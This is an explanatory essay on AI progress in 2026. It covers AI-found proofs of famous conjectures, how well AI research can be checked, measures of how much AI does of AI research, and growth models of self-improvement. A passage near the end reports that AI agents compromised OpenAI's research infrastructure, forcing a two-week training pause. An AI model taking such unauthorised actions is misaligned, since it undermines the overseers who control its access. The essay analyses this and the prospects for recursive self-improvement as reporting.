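Mathematics is a good place to look for new knowledge because the problems are famous and a computer can check the answers. Lean, a programming language for proofs, verifies that each step follows from definitions and earlier results. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but this is much less work than checking the proof, since the statement may be only a few lines long.

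In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved the result within weeks.

OpenAI began training a stronger internal model on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew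 three proofs and repaired 14 others.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, each solved problem cost about 11 times that, which is still very cheap. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly trying examples until one disproved a conjecture.

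#### The Unique Games Conjecture

The conjecture concerns puzzles with many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is extremely hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. If this is true, it is also extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods on many optimisation problems.

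Proofs in this area often use a code, which writes down a value redundantly so that checking a few places will catch mistakes. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that OpenAI's model had invented a completely new one. In messages that Aaronson (2026) quotes in *The Mathocalypse*, she calls it "some crazy recursive construction" and "alien craziness", unlike either of the codes she would have expected. This is strong evidence of originality, because she knew the earlier attempts well enough to recognise a borrowed idea.

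People were also making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result after rumours of the AI proof spread in September. People had also supplied the conjecture and decades of earlier work. It is less clear what guidance people gave the model, because Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote the day after the release that almost no human had yet understood any of the new proofs.

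#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of many short conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, and the task is to find out whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. Better algorithms existed, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted this with algorithms that take about

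2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

steps. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any fixed c. But it shrinks extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, it is 0.66 when n is 2^100 and still 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

The method is recursive. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), each level squares the size of the structure that the algorithm handles and reduces the exponent by a constant factor. This naturally leads to a bound of this kind. For example, if the factor were 1/√2, then after k levels the size would be 2^(2^k) and the exponent would have been multiplied by 1/√(2^k), which is one over the square root of the logarithm of the size.

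Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is unusually clear about who did what. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that models also wrote the Lean proof, and that other copies of the same models reviewed it and compared it with the printed version. This is a weak check that the two versions match, because copies may miss the same errors, but it doesn't affect Lean's check of the steps. Szeider confirmed in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result with a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

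Human experts could also follow the argument. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that two researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The discovery has no practical use at present. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best version just tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. The effect on theory is also smaller than it first seemed. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many results that relied on the old hypothesis still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a similar hypothesis from 1990. Even so, the models found something true that experts had not known and many had assumed was false.

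#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2.

According to Anthropic, a staff member who wasn't a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. It didn't prove the hypothesis but found a new lower bound. Claude generated ideas on a large scale and used numerical tests to weed out bad ones before anyone attempted a proof.

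OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part above 7/8. As a result, the number of primes up to x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) under the full Riemann hypothesis. For x = 10^16, the bound is about 10^14 instead of 10^8. Leech and colleagues found little originality in the method, which the proof describes as making two existing ways of comparing quantities work together. But they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis.

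The full proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. A person contributed much more to this proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began in an easier setting, then steered the work towards another where it might be possible to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the work.

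The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had verified every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). But no human-readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The checks make it clear that the hypothesis is true, but it is hard to say how new the method is because experts can't compare it with earlier ideas until someone extracts the main argument.

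#### The invariant subspace problem

Anthropic posted this proof, which is only five pages long, on 2 December. A linear operator is a rule that transforms a space in a regular way, for example by stretching or rotating it. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every linear operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The problem is whether every linear operator on a Hilbert space, the most familiar type of infinite-dimensional space, similarly maps into itself at least one closed subspace other than zero and the whole space.

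*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, 2026) reports on a paper that shows the answer to the problem is no by constructing a counterexample. An internal Claude model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built counterexamples in other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s, so the general strategy was familiar, but for decades nobody had managed to make one work in a Hilbert space.

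#### How original the results are

These results vary a good deal in originality. The new code in the Unique Games proof surprised an expert, while the 7/8 result mainly combined two known methods. If both count as "recombination", then a system limited to recombination can still make discoveries.

In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that settling P versus NP, now perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. But he also admits that in 2022 he hadn't imagined that AI would find proofs for him within five years, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

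One later result counts somewhat against his view. The time needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and an AI algorithm from October had brought ω down to 9/4. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that no algorithm can do better. The proof had to rule out every possible algorithm, as a proof that P differs from NP would. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected any proof of this type to be much easier than P versus NP, though this one may still turn out to be.

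### The disputed enzyme discovery

Outside mathematics, even showing that a discovery is new can be hard. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude while using it. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Anthropic told *The New York Times* in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations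 and that its biology team can't read them.

If Anthropic is right about the data, and people gave Claude little guidance, this was an independent rediscovery. Claude would then deserve nearly as much credit for ability as it would for a first discovery, although the finding was not new to the world. If the Copenhagen team's work reached the model, the search is much weaker evidence of its ability. And if people at Anthropic pointed the agents towards a promising family of enzymes, they deserve part of the credit. The result would look the same in all these cases, so outsiders would need the full prompts, the agents' records and the training data to tell them apart.

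A famous open problem in mathematics avoids much of this trouble. Experts would probably have heard if someone had already solved it, and they can check a proof without knowing where it came from. With the enzymes, nobody had established by early October what the system does, and finding out takes laboratory work.

### Work without a reliable check

The rarer a good attempt is, the more reliable the check has to be. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 solves a hard problem, and the check wrongly passes one bad attempt in 1,000. Out of 100,000 attempts, about 101 will pass, and 100 of those will be wrong. A person who read them all could still find the right one, but a model trained on them would mostly learn to produce wrong answers that pass the check. The proof checker Lean hardly ever accepts a false step, so mathematicians can use it to search for very rare successes. A panel that judges business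 plans or research proposals makes far too many mistakes for that kind of search.

How much this matters depends on whether skills learned on tasks with checkable answers carry over to tasks without them. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by reinforcement learning also improved on other kinds of tasks, while copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at them. But the other tasks must have had answer keys too, since the researchers could score them so easily. The experiment therefore shows that skills can spread to tasks a model didn't practise, but not whether they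 spread to tasks where nobody can say for sure what a good answer is.

For those, the usual measure is human preference. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), people compared answers from the company's first reasoning model with answers from the earlier GPT-4o. They strongly preferred the reasoning model for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some ordinary language tasks, such as personal writing. That model is now very old, and developers have since added many other kinds of training.

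The mathematical papers offer more recent evidence, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether it is well explained. The OpenAI model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture wrote it up so badly that Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It left important points unclear, and its citations were often irrelevant. Alpöge's 250,000 pages are a more extreme example. In these cases, a superhuman ability to find proofs came without even an ordinary ability to explain them. This may partly reflect priorities. A developer that cared mainly about correct proofs would have had little reason to train for clarity, and OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

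Developers can also try to build better checks for such work. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used a separate language model to grade answers against a list of specific criteria for each question, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular warning sign. Models trained this way gave better medical answers than models trained on a single overall score. This extends reinforcement learning to questions without one right answer, but someone has to know what belongs on the list. For questions at the edge of current knowledge, often nobody does, and a language model judge can be fooled in ways that Lean can't.

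## How much of AI research AI systems can do

A computer can check some parts of AI research within minutes, such as whether a program runs or how well a trained model scores. Other parts take months to judge, such as whether a line of research was worth starting. Models learn best where checks are quick and reliable, so they should be better at writing code than at deciding what to study. The evidence from inside AI companies mostly fits this, with some odd exceptions. It covers four activities: writing code, running experiments that someone has specified, choosing the next step in an investigation, and choosing the problem.

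Most of the figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models they are measuring. Both also publish unfavorable results, but they decide what to measure and often use one AI model to grade another.

### Writing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, because its records omit some of Claude's work and some of the remaining code is in files that no person wrote by hand. Its leaders have publicly given estimates of 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

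The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code rather than only suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an engineer who used to merge 100 lines a day now merges 800. If the AI needs twice as many lines to do the same job, the 800 lines are worth 400 of the old ones. If half of the new code is extra tools and tidying up, worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the total value is 200 + 20 = 220 old lines. The value of the engineer's code has then risen only 2.2-fold, and code is only one of the things an AI company needs.

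Some of the extra work is still useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so it didn't save the company four years of work.

The quality of Claude's code has improved too. Many of Anthropic's staff think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges each attempt and counts it as a success if the agent clearly finished the job without needing correction.

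Anthropic also checked whether an automated Claude reviewer would have caught the bugs behind past failures of its website. The reviewer would have been a valuable addition to checks by the company's engineers, who had missed all of these bugs, but it would have caught only about a third of them.

Code can also pass every automatic test and still be unusable. Chan and colleagues cite research on SWE-bench, a standard test in which models fix real bugs. The research found that many passing solutions would not be merged into the projects they were written for. Companies that count only passing tests will therefore overestimate how much work they have saved.

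### Running experiments that someone has specified

Anthropic gives each new model a small test of experimental work. The model gets code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

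This is strong evidence that Claude has become better than people at a certain kind of optimisation, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. As the company points out, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. If a program wastes 98% of its time, removing the waste makes it 50 times as fast. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains leading models, which is probably why AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

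Models have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores 15 months later.

In a more ambitious experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers study a substitute for that situation, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. The measure of success is

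share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

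The comparison with people makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have spent 80 hours on the problem, a tenth of the agents' total. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those in Anthropic's products. This last caveat matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a system that makes hundreds of attempts to raise a single score may find a method that works only on the small models it was tested on, while a company needs methods that work at full scale. The agents could carry out a research project with a clear score, but they didn't produce an improvement that Anthropic could put directly into its next model.

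### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025):

1. They time human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software.
2. They run an AI model on the same tasks and record which ones it completes.
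3. They fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each length of task, measured by how long a person takes.
4. They read off the length at which the chance is 50%, which they call the model's 50% time horizon.

A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may finish such a task in ten minutes.

| Model | Approximate date | 50% time horizon |
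|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | March 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Anthropic. The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower limit because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that a January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With so few tasks, a handful of lucky or unlucky results could considerably change the estimate of a long time horizon.

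A 50% success rate is also too low for many purposes. METR therefore publishes an 80% time horizon as well, which is always much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about an hour and ten minutes. The usual S-shaped curve for these estimates is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two time horizons for Opus 4.6 give a b of about 0.6. By this formula, the model would complete about 70% of three-hour tasks and 40% of tasks that take a person 24 working hours. So its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, but it also fails surprisingly often on short ones.

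METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, and most work inside a company doesn't. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers show how much this may matter. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed these shares of research tasks without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
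|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents in October 2026 therefore succeeded less often on real tasks of two to four hours than Opus 4.6, an older model, does on test tasks of about three hours, according to the curve. The two success rates aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and the ways of judging success differ. But a lower rate on real tasks is to be expected if they are vaguer than test tasks and depend more on knowledge of the company's own systems.

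Even so, success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and success on the longer ones nearly tripled. The real improvement may have been greater, because researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and probably hand over harder ones as the agents get better.

The rates also vary widely by type of work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. The expected pattern, in which AI does well at code and badly at judgement, is therefore too simple. Monitoring a training run takes some judgement, but usually only a few things can go wrong. Code that serves models to users is easier to get wrong because it has to be fast, reliable and compatible with a lot of other software.

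### Choosing the next step

Most research decisions are small, such as which setting to change or which suspicious number to look into. Anthropic tested Claude on these decisions using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude Code to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment, and asked them what to do next. A separate Claude, which had access to how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

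In November 2025, the best model beat the person's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

All 129 moments were chosen because the person had made a mistake, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in ten, the model would have the better idea at about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%), so a researcher who always followed Claude's advice would usually do worse.

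The improvement over time is more informative, since all the models were tested on the same moments. The test also suggests that Claude could be useful as a second opinion, because a researcher who can recognise a better idea can use the good suggestions and ignore the rest. How often researchers would recognise one is unknown, because the judge in this test had hindsight.

Chan and colleagues cite a study in which language models sometimes predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would work. If that ability is reliable, it could save a lot of compute, since most of a company's research budget goes on experiments rather than on training the models it releases. But Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Debugging consists largely of choosing what to check next, so these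 failures are evidence against the idea that models have mastered small decisions.

### Choosing the problem

People still make nearly all the large decisions in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorted the text that agents produced for the company's researchers into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. In January, most of the agents' output was code. By August, they were producing more of everything, and their output had grown notably in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

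The share of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because a one-page plan can lead to 10,000 pages of code. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic similarly says that people's main remaining advantages are choosing problems, judging which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods could give models this kind of judgement, though it suspects that research judgement may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. The mathematical results of late 2026 don't settle the question, because people had posed the problems, some of them more than a century earlier. A direct test would have to let AI systems set a company's research agenda for months and compare the results with those of a human team, though good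 results over one year could still be luck.

Outside researchers from METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. They concluded that AI can't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training entirely by itself, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it may soon be able to.

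### Whole projects

Combining all four activities is harder than doing any one of them, because a bad early decision can waste all the work that follows. In a 2026 series of "shadow evaluations" co-led by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, agents had six days and $3,000 of credits to do research. They produced two papers, and both were rejected.

This is a useful corrective to tests in which someone else has chosen the goal and the scoring method, but the sample is very small. At a conference that accepts one paper in four, two average human-written papers would both be rejected 56% of the time.

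The budget was also small, at $500 a day. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November. Anthropic's safety agents had six times the budget of the shadow evaluations and a much clearer target. The rejections are therefore good evidence that agents can't reliably turn a modest budget into publishable research, but weak evidence about what a leading company could do with its best models and a hundred times the money.

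A published paper is also an imperfect goal for AI agents, because they could speed up AI research a good deal without producing one. Reviewers want an original idea and a clear explanation, whereas a company that wants a better model may be satisfied with 50 dull improvements that nobody would publish.

Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. Workshops usually accept less finished work than the main conference, so this doesn't contradict the shadow evaluations. Together, the results suggest that agents can sometimes produce a minor paper but can't reliably produce a good one.

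#### An agent that rewrote a research agent

The project most relevant to an intelligence explosion is for an agent to improve the system that does the research. In July 2026, the company Weco AI reported that an agent had rewritten its research agent, which counts as recursive self-improvement.

An agent that rewrites agents creates a compounding loop only if each rewritten agent is also better at rewriting agents and the gains continue round after round. Suppose the first rewrite fixes the worst faults and improves results by 20%, the second adds 5% and the third adds 1%. The final agent would be about 27% better than the original, but improvement would nearly have stopped. Chalmers's example of gains that keep halving describes the same problem.

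An agent that scores higher on a set of machine learning tasks may only have learned tricks that suit those tasks, without getting better at redesigning itself. The clearest test would be to give the original agent and the rewritten one the same budget to build a successor, then compare the successors on new tasks. If the rewritten agent built the better successor, and that successor built a still better one, the self-improvement would be compounding for as long as the pattern continued.

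An agent can also gain only so much from rewriting its scaffolding, the software around the model. Better scaffolding can help a lot, as it did in the tests with obscure programming languages, but weaker models gained little from the same tools. An agent that kept rewriting only its scaffolding would probably run out of improvements unless someone also trained a better model.

### How much of the work AI leads

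Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) tries to combine all these activities into a single figure. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from general instructions, and people only supervise. Claude worked at least as a collaborator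 on more than 90% of the work measured, but none of it was fully autonomous.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. The figure would jump if Claude's contribution to many tasks grew only slightly, but enough to count as leading them. Claude also rated its own involvement, and nobody outside the company has repeated the exercise.

If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the time, making it about 35% faster rather than 26%. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up the tasks that people still lead. It could be smaller if people spend the time they save checking the AI's work.

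By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The ratio measures activity rather than results, so eight hours an agent spends pursuing a bad idea count the same as eight hours in which it does the work of a whole team.

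OpenAI's agents also still need a lot of help, according to its September figures. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The name is fair, since an intern also needs supervision and doesn't choose the company's strategy.

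Several teams at OpenAI held regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to AI agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Agents can also slow a company's research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. While it tightened security, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Estimates of how much agents speed up research should subtract delays like this.

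### What researchers say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude the extra tools and tidying up that inflate the amount of code.

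Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. People find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, especially if they haven't worked without it for a year. They also tend to remember an agent's big successes better than the time they spent finding its mistakes. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown probably no longer applies, but programmers may well still misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

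METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier survey, which Anthropic used as evidence in its February risk report. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Even an accurate measure of how much AI research AI systems can do would not show how much faster AI is improving. A researcher who writes code 4 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. If half of a project's time goes on work that AI speeds up fourfold and the other half on waiting, the project takes 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8 of the original time, which makes it 1.6 times as fast.

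Estimates differ on how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up overall AI progress. Anthropic said that to double overall progress, the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, strongly doubts this and guesses that progress would double if researchers did their work about 5 times as fast. On that guess, a true fourfold gain would already have sped up progress a great deal, and the post's author would expect powerful AI much sooner if the survey's figure were right.

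### Whether AI is improving faster

The most direct way around these problems is to measure how fast the models improve instead of how busy everyone is. METR tried this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reviewed data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

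The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

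Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that the public can't use. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much less plausible that Mythos brought a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. The public models alone could fit that explanation, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. If the pace has risen by a factor of only 1.3, the lowest figure that METR said wouldn't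 surprise it, the same share means AI alone has raised it by a factor of 1.24.

This is better evidence than any code count or staff survey because it concerns the models the work produced. It also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

However, the benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning improves performance most easily. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on these tasks without improving any faster on vaguer work. This matters because the evidence on choosing problems suggests that AI research needs vaguer work too.

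Outsiders also can't properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. Its researchers disagreed about some of the details. METR wrote in a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models may already have passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

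Doubling the pace of progress would fit two years of progress into one, which is well short of an intelligence explosion, where they would fit into a few months. It also wouldn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, the gains that engineers report are still too small for that.

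## Whether AI progress can outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas

Even if AI systems could do all of AI research, their self-improvement might slow, because each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms, research effort had risen substantially while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components that fit on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

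The chip example is less discouraging for an intelligence explosion than it looks. If density doubled every two years for 40 years, it doubled 20 times. An 18-fold rise in the number of researchers is a little over four doublings, so chip makers got nearly five doublings of density for each doubling of the number of researchers. If denser chips had somehow supplied new researchers in proportion to their density, there would have been far more than enough to keep up with the harder problems.

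Doubling research effort raises productivity much less in the US economy as a whole. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of about 0.32 doublings of productivity per doubling of research effort, and Epoch AI's own attempt to replicate it gave 0.25. At 0.32, doubling productivity takes almost nine times as much research. Ideas can get harder to find at both this rate and the higher one above, so the outlook for AI depends on which rate AI research is closer to.

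### The growth equation

Economists describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed in 1995. For AI software it is

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is software quality, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- L is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
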